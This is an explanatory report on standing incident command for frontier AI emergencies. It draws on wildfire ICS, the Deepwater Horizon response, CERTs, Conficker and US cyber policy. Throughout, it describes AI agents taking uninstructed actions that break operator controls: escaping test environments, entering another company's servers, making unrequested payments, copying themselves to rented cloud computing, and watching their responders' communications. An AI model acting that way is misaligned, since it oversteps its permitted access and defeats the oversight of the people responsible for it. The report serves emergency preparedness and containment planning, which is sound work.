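# Standing incident command for frontier AI emergencies

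## What incident command is, and what would count as an AI emergency

Incident command is a temporary chain of authority, with roles agreed beforehand, that runs the response to one emergency and then dissolves. One person, the incident commander, is responsible for the objectives and conduct of the response. When several bodies have legal authority over the same event, their representatives may jointly set a single list of objectives, an arrangement called unified command. The best-known version of incident command is the American Incident Command System (ICS), which began with California's wildfires in the 1970s. Responders across the United States now use it for all hazards. The national framework around ICS covers everything from traffic accidents to major disasters and supplies a "shared vocabulary, systems, and processes", according to *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident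 Management System*, a course from FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

Artificial intelligence has no settled equivalent of incident command. In May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and academia to discuss how to manage AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the resulting report in November, still lists as future work the division of responsibilities among model developers, the organisations that deploy models and the people who use them. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal documents have used since autumn 2026 for what most other sources call advanced AI.) The open question is whether AI laboratories, governments and cloud computing companies should settle roles and authority before an emergency or assemble a team once one begins.

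### Plans, playbooks, teams and command

Organisations that prepare for cyberattacks already have words for most of what such a settlement would contain, though the words are easy to confuse.

An incident response plan is the top-level document. *The incident response plan*, from the technical publisher Packt, describes it as an outline of an organisation's whole response capability, including the response team's mission and the people it serves. A playbook is a written sequence of steps and decisions for one type of incident, such as a stolen password. According to Packt's *The incident response playbook*, responders may depart from the playbook when the incident calls for it, but the rules for escalation, meaning whom to bring in as a problem grows, belong in the plan. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes an official set of playbooks for civilian federal agencies. Its *Federal Government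 Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives them common definitions, criteria for a response and thresholds for coordination and reporting.

A computer emergency response team, or CERT, handles security incidents and coordinates the response to them. According to O'Reilly's *Incident Response Fundamentals*, before an organisation adopts a playbook, it needs staff to run it and "the policy backing to enforce it". That backing is likely to be weak in many arrangements. A team may know how to shut a service down but have nobody present who is allowed to give the order.

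A command structure fills that gap by establishing who gives orders and who carries them out. CISA's *Incident Response Plan (IRP) Basics* advises every organisation to appoint an incident manager who directs communication, updates interested parties and delegates tasks, but does no technical work. The manager also keeps track of time, because people in a crisis misjudge how much has passed, and someone absorbed in reading logs is unlikely to notice that two hours have gone by.

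Each of these can exist only on paper, and "standing" means that it is ready to use. A standing plan lists names and telephone numbers, including deputies for nights and holidays. Staff have rehearsed a standing playbook, usually in a tabletop exercise, where a facilitator gives them a scenario in stages and they talk through what they would do. (CISA's example opens with the head of communications receiving a reporter's email about rumours of a hack.) A standing CERT already knows its counterparts at suppliers and in government. A standing command structure also has severity levels, which determine whom responders must tell and what they must do, and decision rights, which set out in advance who may order a given step, such as stopping a training run.

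Decision rights are the hardest part of incident command for organisations to improvise. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, counts "actionable decision authority" among the conditions of an effective response. This means that somebody must clearly hold the power to take disruptive steps, such as disabling an application or pausing the further training of a model. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon's cloud business, writes that teams that respond well did their governance work before an incident. He tells companies to draw up a containment decision tree in advance, setting out what they can isolate without breaking their own service and the consequences of doing nothing.

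A duty to report incidents does not provide incident command. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the industry body of the leading developers, distinguishes reporting, which runs one way from a company to an authority after the event, from response, which happens in real time and involves everyone affected. It warns against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the ability to respond. The Forum's members would have to comply with such mandates, so they have an interest in playing them down, but the point seems right. A regulator can learn from a complete report received three days later, but receiving it does not contain the incident.

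### Two kinds of emergency

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the May workshop, proposes sorting AI incidents by whether the AI is the object or the subject. It counts AI as the object when somebody attacks it, for example by stealing a model, and as the subject when its misuse or malfunction causes harm. The two emergencies that matter most for incident command are the theft of a laboratory's model, where the AI is the object, and a model taking unauthorised actions on outside systems, where it is the subject.

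A thief would steal the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the laboratory's monitoring or permission. Closing the thief's account does not bring the copy back. Gekker and colleagues warn that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. They also estimate that defences against the best-resourced state attackers would take at least five years to build and would need active government support. Three of the paper's contributors work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories, as the paper discloses, and outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. But if it is even roughly right, laboratories will spend years holding weights that a determined state could steal, so they need to know what they would do immediately after a theft.

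The US government now has a definition of the other emergency. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance issued in October by NIST, CISA and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. The guidance covers agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and act in pursuit of a goal. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys a malicious command that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed and the attack, rather than the agent, as the primary cause.

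An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment, and a monitor might end the run before the agent uses it. Nobody would be harmed, but the laboratory would have learned that its containment had a flaw.

The October wording sets a lower bar than the working definition Raunak and Cihon showed in May, which required an AI system to have caused harm. A control incident may happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside. A response team can now act when a limit is broken, without waiting for someone to be harmed. The weak point is the word "significant". The agencies list severity scoring among the areas for future work and recommend that organisations set their own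 criteria and severity scores, so for now the laboratory whose agent misbehaved also decides whether the misbehaviour was serious enough to count.

The guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from the cybersecurity incidents that CERTs have handled for decades, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. Suppose an agent that is supposed to solve a test inside a closed environment instead gets into another company's server, as OpenAI's agents did at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026. The laboratory has a control incident because its agent broke the limits of the task. The other company has a cybersecurity incident, and it may not know that the intruder is an AI agent or whose agent it is. If an agent uses a payment account it was properly given to make a transfer nobody asked for, that is also a control incident, although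 no one has broken into a computer. Theft of weights by a human spy is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the model did nothing.

The distinction determines who finds out first. In the server example, the laboratory's staff can see what the agent did and the victim's staff can see what happened to the server, but for a while neither group may know about the other. The training organisation SANS now asks companies in a readiness questionnaire whether their plans cover whom to call and what to ask for if a supplier's internal test breaches their systems.

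Loss of control is much worse than a control incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other definitions differ in ways that matter to a responder. The Institute for Security and Technology, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), defines loss of control only in terms of the operator, who can no longer constrain unintended outcomes or return the system to a safe state. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Apollo Research surveyed such definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and concluded that they vary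 too much to yield a common one.

When an operator can no longer stop an AI system, a cloud company or a government might still be able to for a time. On Apollo's scale, this is roughly "bounded" loss of control, where the damage is severe and containment is difficult but possible. A command structure would have the most to do at this stage, because the operator knows the system best but has no way left to stop it and must hand over to others.

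### Who holds which means

The means of response lie with four parties, and each lacks something that another one has.

| Party | What it can do | What it lacks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Stop training and test runs; revoke an agent's credentials and customers' access; lock the weights or return to an earlier version | Access to machines it does not run; sight of the damage elsewhere; legal force |
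| Cloud provider | Suspend computing; keep logs of what ran, when and on whose account | Knowledge of what the model is and what it was supposed to do |
| Affected outside company | Rotate credentials (replace its passwords and keys); isolate its systems; preserve evidence | Any way to stop the agent at its source; often, knowledge that an AI agent is involved |
| Government | Use legal powers; draw on intelligence and counterintelligence; negotiate with other states | Detailed knowledge of the model; direct control of the machines |

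One can argue for leaving command with the laboratory. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that, unless regulation changes substantially, only developers are likely to stop a truly adversarial system before it gets past the earliest stage of containment, so they should build internal circuit-breakers and protocols for reporting worrying behaviour. Developers also know things outsiders do not, such as what safety problems arose during development. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, while competition rewards speed. The party best placed to act first therefore bears all the losses from a false alarm but only part of the harm from a delay.

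A laboratory can shut down only the machines it controls. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computing. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. The laboratory could stop every run in its own data centre, but the copy would keep running. A cloud provider can suspend the hardware, a step that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) singles out for loss-of-control emergencies. But someone must first tell the provider which customer account the copy is using, and the provider must believe them. If the machines are in another country, the request may have to go from government to government because, as Gekker and colleagues note, private companies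 cannot conduct foreign relations.

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to measure this dependence by writing scenarios for four classes of threat and rating which government capabilities each scenario would need. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a gap in any one would make the response fail. Few capabilities were this critical in the biological scenarios. The team also judged existing institutions less able to improvise in a loss of control than in a biological or cyber emergency. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the evidence is thin, and they treat the results as tentative. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the table.

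According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, retain the logs they control and, after a serious incident, notify the provider and then the authorities. These duties don't put anyone in charge of coordinating what the provider, the cloud company and the authorities do next.

### What cannot wait for the day

Preparation can be too specific. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations did not account for the transmission without symptoms that defined COVID-19. A playbook for AI emergencies could fail in the same way, because it describes an imagined incident. Decision rights are less vulnerable to this problem, because a rule such as "The head of security may stop any run without asking the chief executive" applies whatever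 the agent is doing.

Authority granted in advance has its own costs. Someone will eventually use it on a false alarm, halt an expensive training run or cut off a paying customer, and have to defend the decision afterwards. That is a reason to keep the list short. Much of what follows an emergency can be left to negotiation at leisure, including compensation, the technical explanation and most of the public account. The candidates for prior assignment are the steps where the harm grows faster than people can agree on who should act:

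- who may stop a run or withdraw a model from use;
- on whose word a cloud provider will suspend a customer;
- who contacts an outside company whose systems an agent has entered;
- who brings in the government, and which part of it;
- who decides that it is safe to start again.

The evidence for whether each of these belongs on the list comes from records of real emergencies and the better rehearsals. These records show who knew what, who had the power to decide, and how many hours passed between learning of the problem and deciding what to do. An agreement in advance could have saved most of those hours if they were spent finding the right person or settling whether that person was allowed to act, but it would have saved few if they were spent finding the facts.

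## The Incident Command System, from California wildfires to the Deepwater Horizon spill

Over 13 days in 1970, wildfires in California burned more than half a million acres, destroyed 700 structures and killed 16 people. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the fire agencies cooperated as best they could, but poor communication and coordination hampered them. The US Forest Service lists several problems at the time: too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies had different structures and terms, their radios were incompatible, and lines of authority were unclear. "Probably the worst problem" was that incidents had unclear objectives or none at all.

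In 1971 Congress gave the Forest Service money to design a better system. The Forest Service, two state agencies and four local fire departments in southern California built it in a programme called FIRESCOPE. It took them until 1976 to agree on common terms and procedures, and until 1982 to put ICS fully into use. According to FIRESCOPE's *Past, Current and Future Directions* (1988), the design cost about $5 million and putting it into practice another $12 million to $14 million. In 1982 the agencies also held their first system-wide exercise, a simulation of several major fires at once. The funding ended that year with about 60% of the planned programme complete. AI laboratories could copy the finished design, which should save years, but they would still have to reach agreements with each other and with governments. Reaching agreement took the fire agencies about a decade, even though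 they shared a hazard and already helped one another.

Fire departments soon used ICS for floods, chemical accidents and plane crashes as well. It became the national standard after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when a presidential directive called for one approach to emergencies at every level of government. In March 2004 the Department of Homeland Security issued the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which has ICS at its core, and state and local agencies had to adopt it to keep receiving federal preparedness money. *The History of FIRESCOPE in California*, published by the state's emergency office (Cal OES), describes the fire programme as the model for NIMS. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that successive revisions simplified the original system and let critical management functions atrophy.

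### How the parts fit together

Whoever arrives first takes command. If one engine answers a call to a burning rubbish bin, its officer is the incident commander and does every job. As more engines arrive, the commander delegates work to four sections. Operations fights the fire, planning collects information and drafts the plan, logistics supplies people, equipment and communications, and finance tracks the costs. The commander fills a position only when the incident needs it and takes the job back as the incident shrinks. If a more senior or better qualified officer arrives, the first commander briefs the newcomer and explicitly hands over in a "transfer of command", so everyone knows who is in charge. Each person reports to one supervisor, so nobody receives conflicting orders.

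ICS also limits how many people report to one supervisor to between three and seven, with five as the ideal. If a commander has five subordinates and each of them has five more, the organisation has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 people, but the commander deals directly with only five. Another level brings the total to 156. However, each new level adds one more person who must pass on a report before it reaches the commander.

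This structure depends on a shared vocabulary, so that "operations section chief" means the same job to a firefighter from Los Angeles and a federal forester. It also depends on the incident action plan, which sets objectives for a fixed period, usually 12 hours. Even the simplest plan has to cover what the responders want to achieve, who is responsible for each part, how they will communicate and what they will do if someone is hurt. When the period ends, the planning section writes a new plan. If a laboratory's AI agent had entered another company's systems, the operations section would revoke the agent's credentials while the planning section used the logs to work out where else it had been. An agent can do a lot in 12 hours, so the first periods would probably have to last only an hour or two.

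Under unified command, the representatives jointly set the objectives and appoint one operations chief, so crews in the field still take orders from a single person. ICS does not automatically settle disagreements among the representatives, but the law on oil spills gives one of them the final word. In American plans for major cyberattacks, unified coordination groups do a job related to that of a unified command.

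### What the research found

Firefighters valued ICS even though it is highly hierarchical and management scholars of the 1990s tended to think that rigid hierarchies cope badly with unstable conditions. *The Incident Command System* (Bigley and Roberts, 2001) offers an explanation based on a close study of one fire department. Commanders who knew the structure well could rearrange it within minutes as a fire changed. They moved people between roles and let whoever had the relevant expertise make particular decisions, whatever their rank. Crews could improvise within the commander's objectives, and the department worked hard to maintain a shared picture of the fire.

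*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined how responders used ICS in nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search-and-rescue teams. ICS proved useful for a range of emergency work, but it worked best when its users already belonged to a common community and the demands were routine for them. The paper concluded that federal efforts to make ICS the organising principle for all disaster management would probably not succeed as intended.

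Donald Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) reached a compatible result by comparing several emergencies, including Hurricane Katrina, using agencies' reports written afterwards. Coordination was better where responders had trusted one another and worked together beforehand. It was worse where people contested the commander's authority and where the responding organisations differed greatly.

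The evidence from Katrina is mixed. *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* judges that unified command succeeded in Mississippi, where officials made decisions jointly at lower levels of command as well as at the top. It proposes four tests for membership of a unified command: authority, working in the same place, parity between the members and a common understanding. But it lists the division of labour between two senior federal officials among the unresolved problems.

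None of these studies compares similar emergencies with and without ICS, so they can't show how much difference it makes. They do agree that it works better when the organizations involved are less varied and their staff have worked together before. An AI emergency could involve a laboratory, a cloud provider, a hacked company and an intelligence agency. That group is about as varied as those in Moynihan's worst cases, and few of their staff have ever worked together.

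### Deepwater Horizon: the company inside the command

The closest precedent for an AI laboratory that has to help contain its own system is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. On 20 April the Macondo well, a mile underwater in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. BP held the lease on the well, and a contractor, Transocean, operated the rig. Oil flowed for 87 days. The government estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels, which BP considered 20% to 50% too high.

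American law already specified who would be in charge. The Clean Water Act, which Congress strengthened in 1990 after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, lets the president direct federal, state and private efforts to remove oil. The president had delegated that power to the Coast Guard, which names a Federal On-Scene Coordinator in advance for each stretch of coast. If a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response. The polluter, or "responsible party", must pay for the clean-up and take part in it, and has a seat in the unified command. If a spill is big enough, the Coast Guard can also appoint a National Incident Commander to handle the politics and coordinate resources across the country. It first did so in 2010, choosing its own head, Admiral Thad Allen.

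Although BP formally took orders, its employees worked throughout the command, and in some chains a Coast Guard member reported to a BP employee, according to *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command* (2010), a preliminary staff paper for the president's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The command post responsible for the well was in BP's Houston headquarters, and BP controlled the underwater robots, the only means of reaching the wellhead.

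The government had little choice. The Minerals Management Service, the agency that regulated offshore drilling, had at most five people in Houston. One of them worked over 80 hours a week and still missed more than half of his daily engineering meetings. *Stopping the Spill* (2010), another National Commission staff draft, reports that senior officials asked two of the agency's employees what they would do if the government took over containment, and both said they would hire a major oil company.

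For the first five weeks, BP set the strategy. Officials checked its procedures for safety hazards and approved them, but did not judge whether a plan was likely to work. BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the leak and told the Department of the Interior that the probability of success was "Medium/High", although its own engineers put the chance at 50% at best. Icy deposits of gas and water clogged the dome, as outside experts had expected.

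The companies did not fully know their own equipment, either. Engineers spent nearly ten days trying to close a valve on top of the well through a control panel that operated a different valve, used only for testing. Transocean had changed the plumbing without properly recording it. The owner of a dangerous system usually knows it best, but a commander still needs to ask when somebody last checked the drawings. For a laboratory, the equivalent of those drawings would be an up-to-date list of which systems an agent can reach and with which credentials.

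### The conflict of interest over one number

BP and the public both wanted the oil to stop, but their interests in measuring the flow differed because the civil penalty depended on the volume spilled. The National Commission's staff give the rate as $1,000 a barrel, or $3,000 in cases of gross negligence. The basic penalty would have been about $435 million for 87 days of flow at the government's late-April estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, compared with $4.9 billion for 4.9 million barrels.

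BP first estimated the flow at 1,000 barrels a day. Government scientists raised the estimate to 5,000 on 28 April, and that remained the official figure until 27 May. The government now thinks the true flow in early May was about 60,000. BP was not solely to blame for the official figure, since the government published it. But BP controlled access to the wellhead, where scientists needed to get pictures or samples to measure the flow.

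Responders told the Commission's staff that they had assumed the worst all along and would have cleaned up the surface oil the same way whatever the estimate. That may be so, but the Coast Guard declared a "spill of national significance" only on 29 April, the day after the estimate rose fivefold, and appointed Allen the day after that. The estimate's effect on efforts to plug the well is easier to trace. On three consecutive days in late May, BP tried and failed to force the oil back down by pumping heavy mud into the well, an operation called a "top kill". BP's head of engineering later said that, at the planned pumping rates, this was unlikely to work if the flow was above 15,000 barrels a day. Federal engineers had modelled the operation using the official estimate of 5,000.

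BP then attributed the failure to damage inside the well. If that was right, sealing the top might force oil out sideways through the rock and up through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it. BP and the government therefore shelved the idea of a tight cap, and serious planning for one resumed only in mid-June. Several government scientists now think the attempt more likely failed because the oil was flowing too fast. On 15 July, BP closed a tight cap and the flow stopped.

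The government tightened its control after the top kill failed. On the night of 28 May, a regulator and a Coast Guard admiral entered a closed meeting where BP's teams were analysing the failure and said they had a right to attend. This surprised BP's staff, because officials had not insisted on it before. On 19 June the Federal On-Scene Coordinator told BP to submit every containment decision for review before acting. In a letter on 8 July, Allen required his own approval at key decision points. Allen wrote in the US Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) that he issued 17 directives to BP aimed at stopping the flow. The National Commission's staff believe that the 8 July letter was his first on controlling the well. If both accounts are right, he issued the directives in the last week of the flow or later.

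That July, two hours before BP was due to test whether the well could stay shut, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed the test for 24 hours. Government scientists consulted more experts overnight, decided that the risks were manageable, and let the test go ahead. BP's head of engineering complained that the scientists slowed the work, and some of their requests did waste effort. For example, three national laboratories spent time interpreting a pressure gauge that was probably frozen. But after 12 weeks of spill, a one-day delay seems justified for an independent review of an irreversible step.

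### What a laboratory could borrow

The arrangement would partly fit an AI laboratory. A laboratory whose agent is loose in someone else's network has the expertise and the controls, and a government that excluded it would soon have to bring it back. The laboratory shares the public's interest in stopping the agent, but their interests diverge on how far the agent got, whom to tell and when to restart, for the same reason that BP's diverged from the public's on the flow rate. It would be sensible for the laboratory to operate the controls and for somebody else, with direct access to the logs from the first hour, to measure the damage. The National Commission's staff suggested a stronger version for oil companies, in which an independent third party, instead of a corporate officer, would have authority to deploy the company's resources.

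Rival laboratories could supply some of the independent expertise, as Exxon and Shell did, but that also needs preparation. The government's calls with oil companies often had 30 or more participants and, by one participant's account, no agenda. BP's rivals worried about legal liability and rarely saw non-public data, and BP said they had their own conflict of interest.

The law would be the hardest part to borrow. Allen could give BP orders because a statute, by then 20 years old, authorized it. That power came from his office, not from his role in the response. When he stepped down as head of the Coast Guard on 25 May and stayed on as National Incident Commander, he lost it, and the homeland security secretary had to delegate it to him again. Without such a statute, a government official at an AI laboratory could only make requests. The same law made BP pay for the response, and by 19 September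 the company had reportedly spent more than $9.5 billion on it. An outside company cleaning up after a laboratory's AI agent would have to recover its costs some other way.

The timing is also discouraging for AI emergencies. The government took ten days to appoint a national commander, and five weeks passed before officials insisted on joining BP's internal meetings. The oil flowed slowly enough for responders to learn during the spill, but an AI agent with stolen credentials, or a thief copying a model, may finish before an outside expert reaches the right people.

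Legal authority did not guarantee acceptance either. Early in the response, BP and the government held joint press conferences, following the Coast Guard's practice of treating the polluter as a partner. When one admiral publicly called BP a partner, the homeland security secretary corrected her on the spot: "They are not our partner!" Many people concluded that BP was in charge. BP added to that impression by going outside the command to give four states $25 million each. Some of the money went on floating barriers, which left fewer for the responders to place where they would do the most good. Allen called the result the "social and political nullification" of the national plan.

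Senior politicians also took over decisions that planners had settled years before. Regional teams had approved the use of chemical dispersants on surface oil in advance, and the first coordinator ordered it. As the controversy grew, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency took charge of the decision and issued her own directives, which baffled responders who knew how much analysis had gone into the original approval. At the end of May the president promised to triple the people and resources committed to the response. The Coast Guard, which thought it was already using everything it had, began to produce regular reports headed "Status on Tripling". Laboratories should expect similar interventions. An engineer's authority to stop a training run may hold at first but be much weaker within hours, once the chief executive and a cabinet secretary become involved.

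### What the system assumes

ICS was developed for wildfires, and one assumption it carries over from them is that responders know where the emergency is. They can put a command post near a fire and draw its edge on a map. The Macondo well was too deep for divers, but it stayed in one place. The assumption held less well for the surface oil, which split into thousands of separate slicks along the coasts of five states. On the busiest day, nearly 48,000 people worked on the response. If each supervisor has five subordinates, an organisation of that size needs seven levels below the commander. According to the Coast Guard's *On Scene Coordinator Report Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011), some local branches grew so large that they became management teams in their own right, which stretched ICS doctrine. Copies of a stolen model could be just as scattered and, unlike oil, would not be visible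 from the air.

Fire and oil also do not react to responders' plans, but a capable AI agent might, because it may be able to observe the people trying to stop it.

The people in an incident command structure are supposed to have practised together. The Coast Guard had held national oil-spill exercises for years, including one in New Orleans in 2002 based on a well blowout about 80 miles from the Macondo site. State officials took part, but no mayors or parish presidents did. The most recent exercise was in March 2010, the month before the explosion, and no cabinet members took part. Most of the officials who later overrode the plan had never rehearsed it. If a laboratory runs tabletop exercises with its security team but without its chief executive, the chief executive may likewise override a plan they have never rehearsed.

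Finally, ICS assumes that everyone accepts the legal authority behind the command. The oil spill statute is one of the clearest in American emergency law, yet two federal documents gave nearly identical national roles to different people, and nobody had reconciled them. The Gulf states were used to hurricanes, for which another law puts the states in the lead and the federal government in a supporting role. All five governors eventually named themselves as their state's representative in the response. In Louisiana, every decision then had to go through the governor's office, where advisers had reportedly spent days working out which of the two laws applied.

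## Cyber emergency teams and the plans built on them

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. A design error made it copy itself too often, and it overloaded an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then connected. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analyzed the worm and had fixes within a day or two, but struggled to distribute them. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so they could not receive emailed recovery instructions. During the worm's first night, a friend of Morris anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but the message took more than a day to get through.

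Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the first CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The team staffed a telephone line around the clock. Hundreds of companies, universities and governments have since set up their own teams. A coordinating CERT takes reports of attacks and software flaws, checks them, works out who else is exposed, presses the software's maker for a fix and publishes a warning.

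It usually does all this without legal power over anyone. It cannot make a manufacturer write a patch, an owner install one, an internet provider disconnect a customer or a victim hand over its logs. CISA, which has slightly more power, can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a dangerous product. It can also subpoena an internet provider to learn who owns a vulnerable device, but it cannot make a private owner fix the device.

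### Conficker: containment by volunteers

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began to spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. Sensors at one research institute recorded about 3,000 infection attempts an hour on the afternoon of 20 November and 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning. Conficker linked the infected machines into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one person can command. Nobody knew who controlled it or what it was for.

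The worm's weak point was the way it received instructions. Every day the infected computers generated a list of 250 internet domains and tried to contact them. The worm's author could control the computers by registering just one of these domains and posting instructions there. Researchers worked out how the list was generated, so they could predict the domains and register them first. The security company FireEye had recently tried the same method against another botnet, but it could not afford to keep registering domains, and the criminals regained control after about two weeks.

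This time companies, researchers and domain registries shared the work. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, describes the effort using interviews with 15 working group members. They also reviewed the draft, so the study's favourable verdict largely reflects their own view of the work.

The organisers set up a mailing list on 28 January 2009, 68 days after the worm appeared. Most of the leaders met a week later in Atlanta, at a conference that happened to be about threats to the domain name system. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, agreed to waive its registration fees, a request it had never received before. The Chinese authorities agreed to block the worm's .cn domains more readily than the group had expected. By 12 February the group had registered every domain on the worm's list for the next ten days.

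The author responded within days. A version identified on 16 February could receive updates without contacting a listed domain. Another, which researchers found later that month, raised the daily list from 250 domains to 50,000 and spread them over 116 top-level domains (endings such as .com), most run by national registries. It would start using the new list on 1 April, which left the group less than three weeks to organise a response in more than 100 countries. Some members also suspected that the author was reading their main mailing list, which by then had at least 300 subscribers. An AI agent with access to a laboratory's email could also read the messages of the people responding to it.

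ICANN had never run an emergency effort with all the national registries, and it used whatever contacts it had. Some registries wanted a court order before they would block a domain that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Nearly all cooperated in the end. On 1 April the group blocked every domain and nothing happened. About a week later the malware's author bypassed the blockade. Infected computers could by then pass updates directly to one another, and the author used this to install software that frightened people into buying fake virus protection.

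On two or three days in March (the study gives both counts), the members failed to register domains they should have, and more machines upgraded to the new version. Nearly a million computers upgraded in all. The members blamed human error, made worse because volunteers with full-time jobs had little time to check the lists. Nobody could assign work or hold anyone to it. As one member said, "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

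They thought their biggest failure was never cleaning up the infected machines. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the worm's older versions. The registries could cut the worm off from its author, but only the computers' owners could remove it, and many of them had pirated copies of Windows or never installed updates.

The government hardly took part. US-CERT, the federal team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, almost four months after the outbreak, although members had been warning friends in several agencies since the winter. One member described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That was a little unfair, because federal money had paid for some of the most useful analysis of the worm.

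None of the members recommended a permanent organisation to manage all threats, because they thought each threat was different and would need different people. This is the best evidence so far against a standing command for AI emergencies, and it comes from people who had done the work. But they did want vetted contacts, rules for sharing data, a formal way to alert the government, and two to five paid staff in place beforehand. ICANN drew the same lesson, creating a procedure for waiving fees in an emergency and beginning to compile a list of security contacts for every national registry. The equivalent for AI would be a list of the people at each cloud provider who can suspend a customer at night, and what they would need to know before doing so.

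### The federal scheme of 2016

President Obama cited the "disorganized response to Conficker" in May 2009 as a reason to reform federal cyber defences. The White House set the main rules for who leads a response seven years later, in its *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41. It divides the federal response into three lines of effort that run at the same time, each with a lead agency for significant incidents.

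| Line of effort | Main tasks | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigate, gather evidence, identify the attacker, find further victims | Justice Department, through the FBI |
| Asset response | Help victims protect their systems, find others at risk | Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA |
| Intelligence support | Build a picture of the threat, identify gaps in knowledge | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |

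The victim looks after its own operations, customers and legal duties. If it is a private company, the government usually stays out of that work and generally lets the victim decide about notifying the public and other affected companies. That deference is reasonable when criminals have robbed a bank, but it would be a poor rule for a laboratory whose AI agent had broken into somebody else's servers, because the laboratory would have reasons to delay notification.

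A "significant" incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. A severity scale issued with the directive runs from 0 for minor events to 5 for an imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, government stability, or lives. Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant. The scale is awkward for AI emergencies because it grades an incident by its likely consequences for the country. A stolen model may do no visible harm for months, but responders need to act on the first day.

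For a significant incident, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The White House can order one, or two of the agencies that regularly work on cyber policy can ask for one. The agencies are required to form one only if the incident affects companies that the homeland security secretary has identified as running infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. That rule would cover an AI laboratory only if it were on the secretary's list. The group normally consists of the three lead agencies and can bring in companies, states and foreign governments.

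The group has no incident commander, although its name resembles "unified command". Under PPD-41, each agency keeps its existing authority and control of its own people and equipment. Policy disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group, an interagency committee. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) makes the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or "an equivalent successor", its chair. Nobody in the scheme can tell a company what it must do next, as the Coast Guard could with BP. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, also from 2016 (CISA, 2023), describes how companies and state and local governments fit in, but it gives nobody that power either.

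### SolarWinds

The best-known use of the scheme began in December 2020. While investigating a breach of its own network, FireEye discovered that spies had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management product from the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, some as early as that spring. FireEye announced the discovery on 13 December, and CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion the same day. Three days later the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announced that they had formed a coordination group. Meanwhile Microsoft, FireEye and the domain registrar GoDaddy took control of the domain that the malicious code contacted and used it to switch off some copies of the code, a technique similar to the one used against Conficker.

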